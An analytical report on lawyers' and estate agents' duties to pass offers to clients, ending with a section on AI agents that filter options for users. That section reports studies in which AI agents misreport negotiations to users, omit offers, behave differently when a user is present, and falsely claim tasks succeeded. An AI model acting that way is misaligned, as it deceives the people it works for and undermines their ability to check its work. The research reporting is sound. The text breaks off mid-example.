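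Van Camp had an obvious reason to keep quiet. He charged by the hour, or claimed to, and he prolonged the case by resisting his client's wish to settle. The other lawyers' silence looks more like neglect than greed.

### Whether lawyers are punished for withholding alone

In all six cases the lawyer had done something else wrong, so nobody can tell how much of each sanction was for withholding the offer. Isola's sanction comes closest to one for failing to inform the client alone. The hearing judge had found him responsible on 11 counts, including six of moral turpitude (a category that covers dishonesty), and recommended two years' suspension. The prosecutors wanted him disbarred. The Review Department rejected every finding of dishonesty, kept only the two counts about communication, and recommended 30 days' suspension and a year's probation. Isola had also practiced for 21 years without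 discipline.

A lawyer can be punished for withholding a single offer. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Private Discipline*, published in May 2026, describes a lawyer whose client was in prison on one matter and faced another. The lawyer did not tell the client about a "desirable plea offer" before the client's release. The lawyer had committed no other violation and had no earlier discipline, and received a private reprimand. This kind of reprimand allows the lawyer to keep practising and does not reveal his or her name.

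The same issue reports a private reprimand over a civil mediation in August 2024. A lawyer represented a parent and an adult child but did not tell the child about the mediation. After the others agreed on terms, the lawyer summarized them to the child by telephone and signed on the child's behalf. Wisconsin found that the lawyer should have told the child about the mediation and explained the agreement properly, and also faulted the lawyer's fee paperwork. In Ohio, a lawyer who failed to tell a client about a settlement conference was suspended for two years, but he had also missed the conference, lied to investigators and made sexual advances to the client's girlfriend, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Who Propositioned Client’s Girlfriend Suspended for Two Years*.

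These examples suggest that courts suspend lawyers when a withheld offer is part of wider neglect and treat an isolated lapse more leniently. But they are weak evidence, because courts publish full opinions mainly in serious cases, and Wisconsin publishes anonymous summaries of only some of its private reprimands. The few cases here also come from six or seven states with different rules and practices. Discipline can be inconsistent even within one state. In *Lowering the Bar*, Gillers (2018) lists inconsistency between New York's appellate courts among the defects of the state's disciplinary system.

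The way clients discover withheld offers also skews the sample. Hydro-Dynamics telephoned the other side because Hiser's office was doing nothing. A client whose lawyer returns calls, meets deadlines and wins a respectable verdict has no reason to ask whether there was an offer. Neglect and withholding may therefore appear together so often partly because neglect leads clients to discover the withholding.

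### Proving malpractice

In Pennsylvania, a client who sues for malpractice must show that she employed the lawyer, that the lawyer failed to use ordinary skill and knowledge, and that this failure caused her a loss. In *Rizzo*, the court treated the duty to report every offer as part of that ordinary skill.

Haines argued that he had merely exercised his judgement about strategy. Stout, who wrote the opinion, agreed that a lawyer is not liable for every considered decision that turns out badly. But the decision must be informed, and a lawyer cannot excuse a lack of ordinary skill by calling it strategy. There was also evidence that Haines wanted a trial to build his reputation as a plaintiffs' lawyer.

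The trial judge had also blamed Haines for failing to learn what the city's offer of a lifetime pension was worth, but the court disagreed. Stout thought Haines's unanswered letters to the city's lawyer were enough, and held him liable only for how he had handled the later remark about "more than 550".

Malpractice plaintiffs usually need another lawyer to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done. Rizzo had such an expert, but the trial judge did not rely on his testimony because the expert had some of the facts wrong. Rizzo won anyway, because the court thought it would be obvious to an ordinary person that a lawyer should tell the client about an offer. Without the need for an expert, a claim about a withheld offer is cheaper to bring than most malpractice claims.

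In *Moores v. Greenberg* (1987), the First Circuit demanded less of lawyers on one point. Ralph Moores, a dock worker injured in Maine, sued the owners of a ship. His lawyer, Nathan Greenberg, was to receive a third of any recovery. There was evidence that the shipowners offered $70,000 and then, during the trial, $90,000, and that Greenberg reported neither offer. The jury rejected the claim, and Moores got nothing. Moores then sued Greenberg, who said the offers had been too low to pass on.

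The federal appeals court did not decide whether a lawyer must report a "patently unreasonable" offer, because it could not say that $90,000 was patently unreasonable. If malpractice law excuses lawyers from reporting absurd offers, it imposes a narrower duty than the ethics rules do. This difference would seldom matter, since a client rarely loses money by missing an absurd offer.

The client must also prove that she would have accepted. Moores said he would have taken the $90,000, and the appeals court left it to the jury whether to believe him. As with missed plea offers, a client gives this evidence after learning how the trial ended. Rizzo had better evidence, because he had authorized Haines to settle at a figure the city was able to pay. Stout contrasted an earlier California case, *Campbell v. Magana* (1960), in which any settlement was speculation because the only offer was $350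 and the client had insisted on at least $100,000.

The other side must also have been willing to pay an amount that the court can identify. An actual offer largely proves this, so clients whose lawyers withheld an offer have an advantage over those who complain that their lawyer negotiated badly. In *Fuschetti v. Bierman* (1974), a New Jersey case without evidence of any offer, the court would not let an expert estimate what the parties might have agreed, because it thought nobody could reconstruct their "private blends of hopes and fears".

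Clients who did settle can face another obstacle. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Muhammad* (1991) that a client may not sue her lawyer over the adequacy of a settlement she agreed to, unless she alleges fraud. The court wanted to encourage settlements and feared that lawyers would avoid them if clients could sue afterwards. A separate opinion in a later case in the same court, *Khalil v. Williams*, rejected that reasoning because the client, not the lawyer, decides whether to settle. The *Muhammad* rule shouldn't affect someone like Moores, who never agreed to anything. It might bar a claim by a client who accepted $50,000 without knowing about an earlier offer of $90,000, although she could argue that hiding the first offer was fraud.

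### How much a lost offer is worth

Damages are meant to put the client where she would have been if the lawyer had reported the offer. They equal what she would have kept from the settlement, less what she kept from the result she actually got. Moores kept nothing from his trial, so only the settlement mattered. The jury in his malpractice case awarded him $12,000:

$90,000 − $30,000 − $5,000 − $43,000 = $12,000

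The $30,000 is Greenberg's one-third fee, and the $5,000 is for expenses he had advanced and could recover only from the proceeds of the case. The $43,000 would have gone to the insurer of Moores's employer, which had paid Moores injury benefits and was entitled to repayment if he recovered from the shipowners. Because he lost, he owed the insurer nothing and kept the benefits.

Moores argued that the insurer might have settled for less than $43,000, but the First Circuit held that he had to prove this and had not. One witness said that the insurer would not discuss a reduction until a settlement was imminent. This part of the ruling is hard on Moores, because Greenberg's silence kept a settlement from becoming imminent. However, another witness said that the insurer would have insisted on full repayment regardless.

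Moores also objected to the deduction of Greenberg's fee. Courts in New York, New Jersey and Minnesota had refused to deduct the lawyer's fee in other malpractice cases, reasoning in part that a negligent lawyer shouldn't collect a fee for bad work. The First Circuit replied that Greenberg was not collecting anything, and that damages exist to compensate the client, not to punish the lawyer.

Another reason was that the client has to pay a second lawyer to sue the first, so ignoring the first fee cancels out the second. A variation on Moores's case shows how this works. Suppose that his first jury had awarded him $12,000 instead of nothing, and leave out the expenses and the insurer. He would have kept $60,000 of the offer after Greenberg's fee, and he kept $8,000 of the verdict. With the fee deducted, his damages are:

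($90,000 − $30,000) − ($12,000 − $4,000) = $52,000

If the court ignores the fee, they are:

$90,000 − $12,000 = $78,000

If his new lawyer also takes a third, Moores keeps about $34,700 of the $52,000 in damages. Adding the $8,000 gives him about $42,700, which is $17,300 less than he would have had if Greenberg had told him about the offer. With damages of $78,000, he would keep $52,000, and the $8,000 would bring him to the $60,000 he should have had.

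Ignoring the first fee therefore compensates the client fully only if the second lawyer charges the same share. The First Circuit noted that there is no reason to expect this. It also saw no reason to give Moores his second lawyer's fee indirectly, since American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. Moores had offered no evidence of what he was paying, so the court left open whether a client could claim that fee directly as part of the loss, as a Tennessee court had allowed. A client in his position would do well to put the new fee agreement in evidence.

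The ruling's reach is limited because the court was predicting how Maine's courts would rule on a question they had not decided. The court also relied on the facts that Greenberg's fee on the $90,000 was easy to calculate and that he had done the work that apparently produced the offer. Many of the decisions against deducting a fee involved lawyers who had never filed the lawsuit.

The trial judge seems not to have deducted a lawyer's fee from Rizzo's damages. The judge awarded him $300,000 for the mishandled settlement, which matches the difference between the $750,000 the city could have paid and the $450,000 verdict. A one-third fee would have reduced that to $200,000. Interest on this part of the award added $150,000, a large sum because nearly nine years had passed since the trial.

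The judge also ordered Haines to pay $150,000 in punitive damages for how he had obtained the $50,000 from his disabled client, what he had concealed to get it, and his overcharging for expenses. These damages were not for his failure to report the city's figure.

### What discipline and damages deter

Moores received only $12,000, but withholding the offer cost Greenberg $47,000, not counting the cost of defending himself. If Moores had accepted the offer, Greenberg would have earned $30,000 and recovered his $5,000 in expenses. Instead he lost both and owed Moores $12,000. Only the $12,000 depended on Moores finding out about the offer. Greenberg lost the other $35,000 because the trial was lost, which a confident lawyer doesn't expect.

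The threat of damages is weak against a lawyer who is sure that he can do better at trial. If Greenberg had won $150,000, Moores would have had no loss to claim, although Greenberg would have taken the same risk with his client's money. Disciplinary authorities could still have charged him, as California charged Isola. Discipline therefore gives even a confident lawyer a reason to report an offer.

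Discipline also suits cases in which the withheld offer was small. Elbert's clients would each have kept $1,200 of the $1,800 after his fee. A lawyer who sued him for one of them at the same one-third fee would earn $400, hardly enough to pay for drafting the complaint. But a six-month suspension can cost a lawyer far more than a small malpractice award. Hiser protested that his would deprive him of half a year's income and force him to close and reopen his practice. The lawyer also bears the suspension himself, whereas an insurer may pay his damages.

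Discipline is less adequate when the withheld offer was large. Isola's 30 days would be a mild penalty for a lawyer whose silence had cost a client hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the client would still need a malpractice suit to recover any money.

Disciplinary cases sometimes bring clients money. The New York court gave Wess credit for partly compensating two of the people who had complained about him. After Carol Scott complained about Elbert, he sent her a cheque for $1,200, the offer less his usual third, but the hearing committee treated it as a bad-faith attempt to get around her complaint. He had also broken the rule that a lawyer must advise a client to consult another lawyer before settling a malpractice claim with her. In New York, a lawyer who pays a client to drop a complaint commits a further offence, and New York Legal Ethics' *Can You "Settle" a Disciplinary Complaint?*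 advises lawyers to arrange any repayment within the disciplinary process.

The Louisiana court made full restitution to Scott a condition of Elbert's probation. He also had to write to the other two women, tell them that it was his fault their lawsuit had failed, and advise them to see another lawyer about a malpractice claim. The conditions did not expressly require him to mention the $1,800 that the insurer had offered each of them eight years earlier.

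## How estate agents must present offers

A homeowner depends on an estate agent to report offers, much as a client depends on a lawyer. But several buyers may bid for the same house at once, and the agent earns a commission, usually a percentage of the price, only if the house sells. Unlike the Model Rules for lawyers, American rules for estate agents also give the buyer's side a way to check that an offer reached the seller.

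### The general duty to inform

Lawyers and estate agents both act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, summarizes the law common to all such agents in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, and section 8.11 covers their general duty to inform the principal. In *Meerdink v. Krieger* (1976), a Washington court applied a duty of this kind to estate agents, requiring "full, fair, and timely disclosure" of every fact the agent knows that is or may be material to the transaction and might affect the principal's interests. The California Department of Real Estate adds a duty to explain and counsel, so that the principal can make an informed decision.

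If an owner lists a house at $500,000 and somebody offers $300,000, the agent could argue under the general duty that the offer is not material because no sensible owner would accept it. The argument is weak, since even a low offer is some evidence of demand, but the agent is the first to judge what is material. A rule covering every offer removes that judgement. Unlike that rule, the general duty also covers facts that are not offers, such as a buyer's remark that she could pay more.

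### The Realtors' standards

Members of the National Association of Realtors, a trade association, agree to follow its *Code of Ethics and Standards of Practice* (2026). Standard of Practice 1-6 requires them to submit offers and counter-offers "objectively and as quickly as possible". Under Standard 1-7, a listing broker, who acts for the seller, must submit all offers and counter-offers until the sale closes, unless the seller has waived this duty in writing.

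The word "objectively" matters most when offers compete. Suppose three people bid for the $500,000 house. The first offers $510,000 but needs a mortgage, the second offers $495,000 in cash, and the third, a client of the listing broker's own firm, offers $500,000 and also needs a mortgage. The buyer's and seller's firms split a 5% commission equally. The listing firm would earn $12,750 from the first offer and $12,375 from the second, but $25,000 from the third, because it would keep both halves. A broker who submits all three offers but talks up the third is not submitting them objectively.

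The listing broker must keep submitting offers to the seller even after the seller accepts one. Under Standard 1-8, a buyer's broker has to submit counter-offers only until acceptance. The difference is sensible because a sale can collapse before closing, and a seller who knows about another offer then has an alternative. The listing broker does not have to keep marketing the house after acceptance. Before the seller accepts a later offer, the broker must recommend getting legal advice, unless the new deal depends on the first one ending.

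Standard 3-2 prohibits members from delaying or withholding a buyer's offer while they try to negotiate their own pay. Like the California lawyer whose client received an offer that waived her fee, an agent may negotiate pay but may not hold back the offer to do so. The Association adopted this wording in June 2025, but the duty is older. GCAR's *Revisions to the Code of Ethics and Standards of Practice* says the Association moved it from Standard 16-16, which many people had misread as a ban on negotiating pay at certain stages.

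A seller can waive the right to hear about offers. This power is broader than the exceptions for lawyers, which generally depend on the client having already answered the offer or delegated the answer. If the waiver is part of the listing agreement, Standard 9-2 requires the agent to make reasonable efforts to explain the agreement's terms before the seller signs, but a seller who signs on the first day can't know what offers will come.

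According to NC Realtors' *2026 PS Student Manual* (2026), disciplinary panels can find a member in breach of one of the Code's 17 broader Articles but not of a standard, though a complaint can cite a standard in support. A complaint about a withheld offer would therefore allege a breach of Article 1, the duty to protect and promote the client's interests, as Standard 1-7 interprets it.

### Confirming that the seller received the offer

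Under Standard 1-7, a buyer's broker who has submitted an offer can ask the listing broker in writing for confirmation. The listing broker must then state in writing, as soon as practical, that the seller has either received the offer or waived the obligation to present it. Standard 1-8 gives the same right to a listing broker who sends a counter-offer.

The Model Rules give no similar right to an opposing lawyer who suspects that offers aren't reaching the client. Lawyers might object to a right to confirmation because their conversations with clients are confidential, but confirming that a client has received an offer does not reveal what the client thinks of it.

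Confirmation is a limited check because the buyer's broker has to think to ask for it, and it comes from the agent under suspicion. A dishonest agent could lie, although a false written statement would be useful evidence later. The confirmation also doesn't have to describe how the agent presented the offer or what advice the agent gave with it.

Some multiple listing services, which run shared databases of homes for sale, have their own rules. Under HiCentral MLS's *Presentation of Offers and Counter-Offers*, the listing broker must arrange to present all offers as soon as possible or give the buyer's broker a satisfactory reason for not doing so. EBRD's *Selling Procedures* let the buyer's broker take part in presenting the offer, subject to the seller's written instructions. The buyer's broker can therefore hear whether the listing broker has left out a term, but can't stay while the seller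 and listing broker evaluate the offer. The New York County Lawyers' Association rejected a similar arrangement for settlement offers in 1925.

### Florida's statute and written directions

The Realtors' Code binds only the Association's members, but states license all estate agents and can impose the duty by law. Section 475.278 of the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) requires agents to present all offers and counter-offers in a timely manner unless a party "has previously directed the licensee otherwise in writing".

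In Florida, both single agents and transaction brokers must present offers. A single agent owes the client loyalty and full disclosure. A transaction broker gives more limited help, possibly to both buyer and seller, and does not owe either of them undivided loyalty. A seller is entitled to hear about offers even from an agent who is also helping the buyer. Florida law presumes that an agent is a transaction broker unless a document establishes otherwise. The statute does not list the duty to present offers for an agent who has no brokerage relationship with the party.

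Sellers can use the exception to set a minimum offer. Florida Realtors (2021) says that when several buyers compete, a seller may choose to look only at offers above a certain amount. In an example from Daytona Realtors, a seller's agent refuses to present an offer because his firm prefers a different contract form. He may do so if the seller has already told him in writing not to present offers on the form the buyer used. The firm's preference is not enough, because the statute requires a direction from a party.

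Requiring the direction to be in writing avoids some of the disputes that arise when a lawyer relies on what a client said in conversation. But the document shows only what the seller wanted when she signed it. Suppose a seller writes in March that she doesn't want to see offers below $450,000. By June, two similar houses nearby have sold for $420,000, and a buyer offers her $440,000. The statute has no express exception for changed circumstances.

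General agency law might help her. Under section 3.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from changed circumstances that the principal would no longer consent. It is uncertain how a court would apply that rule to a written direction under the Florida statute. At the least, the agent should tell her about the two sales, which are plainly material, and ask whether her minimum still stands.

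The buyer's side can do little to check such a direction. According to Daytona Realtors, a buyer's agent may ask for a copy, but the listing broker does not have to provide one. An agent who suspects a breach can complain to the Florida Real Estate Commission, and a state investigator will look into the complaint. The disciplinary statute, reproduced in The Fund's *One Contract Two Perspectives*, allows the commission to fine a licensee up to $5,000 for each offence, suspend the licence for up to ten years or revoke it.

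### Steering buyers away from low commissions

A buyer depends on an agent before anyone makes an offer, because the agent helps choose which homes she sees. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, examined whether commissions affect that choice, using 653,475 listings from eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. Sellers there typically agreed to pay their own agent's firm about 5% of the price, which it shared with the firm that brought the buyer. The listing agreement fixed the buyer's agent's share in advance, and agents could see that share but buyers could not.

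Of the listings, 59% offered the buyer's side a 2.5% commission and 31% offered 2%. On a home at the average sale price of $479,000, the difference is $2,395. The median agent kept 60% of a commission and passed the rest to the firm, so would earn about $1,440 less by selling a client the home with the lower rate.

Barwick and colleagues counted any rate below 2.5% as low. Homes with low rates were 9 percentage points less likely to sell than other homes listed in the same local market and year. Some of that gap might have been because the homes were less attractive, so the researchers controlled for 148 property characteristics and compared listings of the same property at different times. They also controlled for the quality of the seller's agent and firm, and for the seller's patience, which they estimated from how far the asking price exceeded the price predicted from the home's features.

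After all these adjustments, low-commission homes were 5 percentage points less likely to sell, in a sample where 56% of listings sold. The paper's abstract gives the effect as "5 percent", but relative to the usual chance of a sale it is closer to 9%. The low-commission homes that sold took 12% longer, or about eight days more, and their prices were not significantly different.

A seller's agent who earns less might work less hard, which could explain the gap without any steering. To test this, Barwick and colleagues compared listings of the same type of property by the same agent in the same year that would pay that agent nearly the same amount. For example, a $500,000 home at 2% and a $400,000 home at 2.5% both pay $10,000. The gap was still 5 points. They could not see what sellers' agents earned, so they assumed that the two sides split the commission equally, as about 90% of the 70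 settlement statements they checked showed. When they compared listings by the same seller, the gap was 7 points.

Compared with homes where the commission was above 2.5%, homes at exactly 2.5% were 3 percentage points less likely to sell, and those below it were 8 points less likely. This pattern and the other checks are hard to explain without some steering by buyers' agents.

But the researchers had data on sales and not on showings. They note that agents can influence a buyer by choosing which homes to show, which features to point out and how hard to work on an offer. A buyer whose agent showed her a low-commission home and talked her out of it would look the same in the data as a buyer who never heard of it, so the 5 points can't be read as the share of homes that agents hid. They also measure a loss to sellers, and the study doesn't show whether buyers ended up with worse homes or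 paid too much.

The data are from one region and are at least 15 years old, and the rules on pay have since changed. Arizona Realtors' *Summary of Professional Standards Changes effective January 1, 2026* mentions an amendment the Association made to comply with a legal settlement. Under the current Standard 1-13, agents must tell prospective buyers what they will pay and that the seller's side may contribute. Buyers who know this may be harder to steer. But Standard 3-2 still provides for listing brokers who offer to pay the buyer's broker, so the incentive may remain.

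### Homes the buyer never sees

The duty to present offers does not prevent this kind of steering. Standard 1-8 covers only offers and counter-offers, and a listing is an invitation to make an offer. Suppose an agent shows a buyer ten homes and leaves out an eleventh, which would have suited her best but pays a lower commission. If she bids on one of the ten and the agent promptly reports every counter-offer, the agent has fully complied with Standard 1-8.

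Nobody is likely to ask for confirmation either. When a listing broker withholds an offer, the buyer is waiting for an answer and may become suspicious. The seller of the eleventh home doesn't know that this buyer exists.

Requiring agents to show buyers every listing would be impractical. A seller can read three offers in an evening, but a buyer might face hundreds of listings and hires an agent partly to narrow them down. Since the agent has to leave most homes out, the rule has to address the reasons for doing so.

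The duty of loyalty gives a buyer some protection against an agent who leaves out a home to earn more, because section 8.01 of the Restatement requires the agent to act for the buyer's benefit. The buyer could consent under section 8.06, but the agent would first have to disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the buyer's judgement, unless the buyer has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't want to know them. This protection may be missing in Florida, because a transaction broker does not owe the buyer undivided loyalty, though the broker must still be honest and fair and use skill and care.

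A buyer can protect herself by giving the agent written criteria, such as three bedrooms for under $500,000 in a certain school district, and asking for a list of every home that meets them, including those the agent advises against. She could then check the list against public listings.

Without such a list, a buyer would struggle to prove that her agent had steered her. The agent can nearly always give another reason for leaving out a home, such as a busy road or an old kitchen, and the reason may be true. Barwick and colleagues had to compare hundreds of thousands of listings to detect steering, but a buyer knows only about the few homes she saw.

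## AI agents that filter the options their users see

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model like those behind chatbots, that takes actions for its user instead of only answering questions. It can leave out an option without the user knowing it existed, much as an estate agent can leave out a house that was for sale. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), AI agents already buy goods, book reservations, deal with customer service and help users compare homes. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, mention a service that negotiates bills by phone and agents that screen users' unsolicited messages.

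Pre-filtering occurs when an agent removes options before the user, who is its principal, sees them. This can happen at four points. An agent looking for a hotel may never retrieve a suitable one because it searches the wrong site or stops after the first ten results. It may find the hotel but rank it too low to show. If it negotiates the price, it may refuse an offer the user would have accepted. When it reports back, it may leave an offer out of its summary. Most experiments record what agents chose, not what they told their users, so the evidence is better on searching and ranking than on reporting.

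### Options the agent never finds

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and gained nothing from a purchase that lacked any of them. The customer's agent wrote the search query, chose which businesses to message and paid for one of the proposals it received. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller models.

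When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. As the list grew from three restaurants to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models messaged only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases.

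A business that the agent never messages can't make the customer an offer, so a rule that agents must report every offer would not help her. Telling her agent to consider more businesses might leave her worse off.

### Options the agent passes over

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how AI agents choose among products shown to them. Their mock shopping site displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they made 500 versions of the page with random changes to positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

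All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose. The estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left one about 37% of the time and the bottom right one about 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top left product about 11% of the time and the one to its right about 27%. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. In a simpler test, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price gap was small. Shoppers who delegate the purchase see only what the agent bought, not the page of options that would let them correct that mistake.

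The agents also avoided products labelled "Sponsored". The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so the agents were passing over products that were no worse than the others. Sponsorship hardly mattered in *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), which tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on simulated bookings. In one variant, the platform moved an overpriced option to the top and labelled it a sponsored "best match", but the agents' choices changed only slightly. Liu's agents had clear instructions to buy the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, while Allouah's had to guess what a typical person wants. That may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different models.

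*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a bias that resembles steering by estate agents, though with no sign of a commission. The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers and let them search the web. A separate AI model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing which website it came from. The researchers then compared results from different websites, rotating each list so that position could not explain the choice.

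Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com over other sites with equally suitable hotels, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers also looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. The median agent picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

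When the researchers swapped the site labels on identical content, the agents' choices changed, and supplying missing information about the items weakened their preference for certain sites. Some of this preference could still be sensible, since a site may be more reliable in ways that a search result doesn't show. But a user who asked for a hotel with parking and breakfast would presumably want to hear about one with both, even if it was on a site the agent favoured less.

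Newer models don't clearly filter better. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias switched from the bottom row to the top when the official release replaced a preview version. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), position changed the accuracy of the later Gemini 3 Pro by only one or two percentage points in two tasks, but popularity claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias in most models and more in humans. Position bias may therefore be becoming less of a problem, while preferences among websites may be becoming more of one. Song and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, found these preferences stronger in newer Qwen and Llama models.

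### Offers refused or misreported

An agent can also refuse an offer by accepting another one first. In the Magentic Marketplace, agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. The customer loses nothing if the proposals are equally good, but an agent that pays before the others arrive can't compare them. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving their offers. Their page doesn't cover later models, so this tendency may have weakened since 2025.

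In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked directly at what agents tell the people they represent. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven bargaining games, such as the sale of a used car. In half of the negotiations, the agent worked alone from written instructions, and in the other half it could consult a user. The user was played by another AI model and could not see the conversation with the other side.

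Agents with a user misreported the negotiation in about 13% of games. That figure includes both false statements, such as reporting a $48 offer as $52, and omissions of an important alternative, so it doesn't show how many offers agents withheld. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 15.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller. An AI model judged the transcripts and may have made mistakes, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between models.

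Users who took part still received payouts 13.7% higher on average than users who didn't, and misreporting had almost no correlation with the payout. A user therefore can't detect misreporting from a poor result, just as the Hahn family's good settlement gave them no hint of the offers that Isola had withheld. The rules of the games also gave users only half of a client's protection, because an agent needed the user's consent to accept an offer but could reject one with a counter-proposal without asking her.

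*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models against duties drawn from agency law. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In some scenarios the simulated user tightened her limit during the talks, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met her old limit but not the new one. Agents sometimes asked the user to approve an amount that the other side had not offered, though for all but one model this happened in at most 7% of episodes.

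Liu tested no models larger than 120 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones, so these rates may be too high for the best agents. His benchmark also doesn't count offers that an agent refuses without telling the user. An agent that turns down a good offer fails the test if it gets no deal, but it can still pass if it later gets an acceptable one.

### What legal scholars propose

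Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares the problem to the one in section 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency, which covers an agent's duty to inform the principal. It seems reasonable to him to require AI agents to disclose material information to users. But he points out that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that scientists can't yet reliably check whether it reports its knowledge accurately.

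This difficulty is smaller for offers than for other information. A person can check whether an email offering $450 a day reached the agent, and whether the agent forwarded it, without looking inside the model. Kolt's objection is stronger for options that the agent never retrieved, because somebody would have to decide which ones it should have found.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, focus on an agent's duty of loyalty to its user. A company that deploys an agent can give it a system prompt, background instructions that the user may not see. Riedl and Desai argue that an agent may breach its duty if secret instructions conflict with the user's, and that developers should train agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law.

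*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) draws attention to third parties, since agency law also concerns what they know about an agent's relationship with its principal. Someone whose offer is refused by an AI agent cannot tell whether the user saw the offer, much like a lawyer who suspects that opposing counsel has withheld one from the client.

### How far the lawyer's duty carries over

These arguments are about how the law should treat AI agents, and they don't establish that companies already owe users a report of every offer. Applying the lawyer's duty to AI agents is also an inference, and some parts of the duty fit better than others.

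A lawyer's duty to convey arises when there is an offer, and the same trigger also applies when an AI agent negotiates for a user or summarizes her messages. When a client proposes work, or a seller names a price in reply to the agent, the user has received an offer she could accept. Search results, like house listings, are not offers, so instead of passing on every result, it would be more useful for the agent to disclose which sites it searched, what criteria it applied and how many options it left out.

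Software can meet the duty to report an offer's content more easily than a lawyer can. An AI agent can attach the original message to its summary with almost no extra work, so the user can check a figure like the $52 in Pan and colleagues' example. The agent should still point out the deadline and any unusual conditions, because a user who receives twenty attachments won't read them all.

The lawyer's rule on standing instructions applies less well to AI agents. Clients give lawyers such instructions only occasionally, but users of AI agents depend on them, and an agent can apply them too strictly or too loosely. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.92% without one. One user called her figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.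 The agents in *Faithful Delegates?* that accepted deals under an outdated limit made the opposite mistake. A user's written instruction can also become outdated without the user noticing, as a client's can. An AI agent could reduce all these errors by repeating the instruction back to the user with examples of offers it would refuse.

An AI agent has no fee to protect, but the company that runs it may earn a commission. If the company secretly instructed the agent to favour hotels that paid the company, it would have a conflict of interest much like an estate agent's, and Riedl and Desai's argument would apply. Users could reasonably demand to know about such payments. But disclosing payments would not reveal every bias, because some biases can arise without anyone paying for them. Song and colleagues showed that a model can learn during training to favour a website if that site's items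 are more often the better ones.

AI agents could improve on lawyers most by keeping proof of the offers they receive and convey. Frye's lawyer could not remember whether he had told his client about the plea offers, but software can record each offer when it arrives. This record should come from the system that carries the messages, and the user would need access to it. The model's own account of what it did may be wrong. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, some agents had to cancel a service on a platform that obstructed them, and in 184 of the 440 cases in which they failed, they told the user that they had succeeded.

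Without a record, users may not notice that an agent has served them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's AI model Claude bought and sold things for employees of its San Francisco office for a week. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports 69 participants, each with a $100 budget. According to Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*, the quality of the model affected prices, but users did not notice the difference. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that people with less capable agents could lose money systematically. Checks on average performance may not reveal the problem either. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes research in which changing only an item's title gave it more exposure in AI recommendations, while overall performance stayed about the same.

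The sanctions for lawyers don't carry over directly to AI agents. Riedl and Desai note that agency law encourages loyalty by penalizing disloyal agents, but suspending a program deters nobody unless its maker loses money. The company that designs or runs the agent would therefore have to bear the penalty. A user who sued for a lost offer would still have to show that she would have accepted it, as Moores did, and a log of offers can't prove that. One badly designed agent can refuse offers for thousands of users who each lose a little, so a regulator may be better placed to act than any single user.

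### A freelancer with 200 offers

Suppose a freelance programmer tells her AI agent to refuse any work that pays less than $500 a day. Over three months it receives 200 offers, most of them short, badly paid or irrelevant. One client offers $450 a day for 90 working days, or $40,500 in total. The agent declines the offer without telling her.

The agent has followed her instruction, but she may well have wanted the job. If she usually finds paid work on 60% of working days, she would earn this much over the same 90 days at her normal rate:

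$500 × 54 = $27,000

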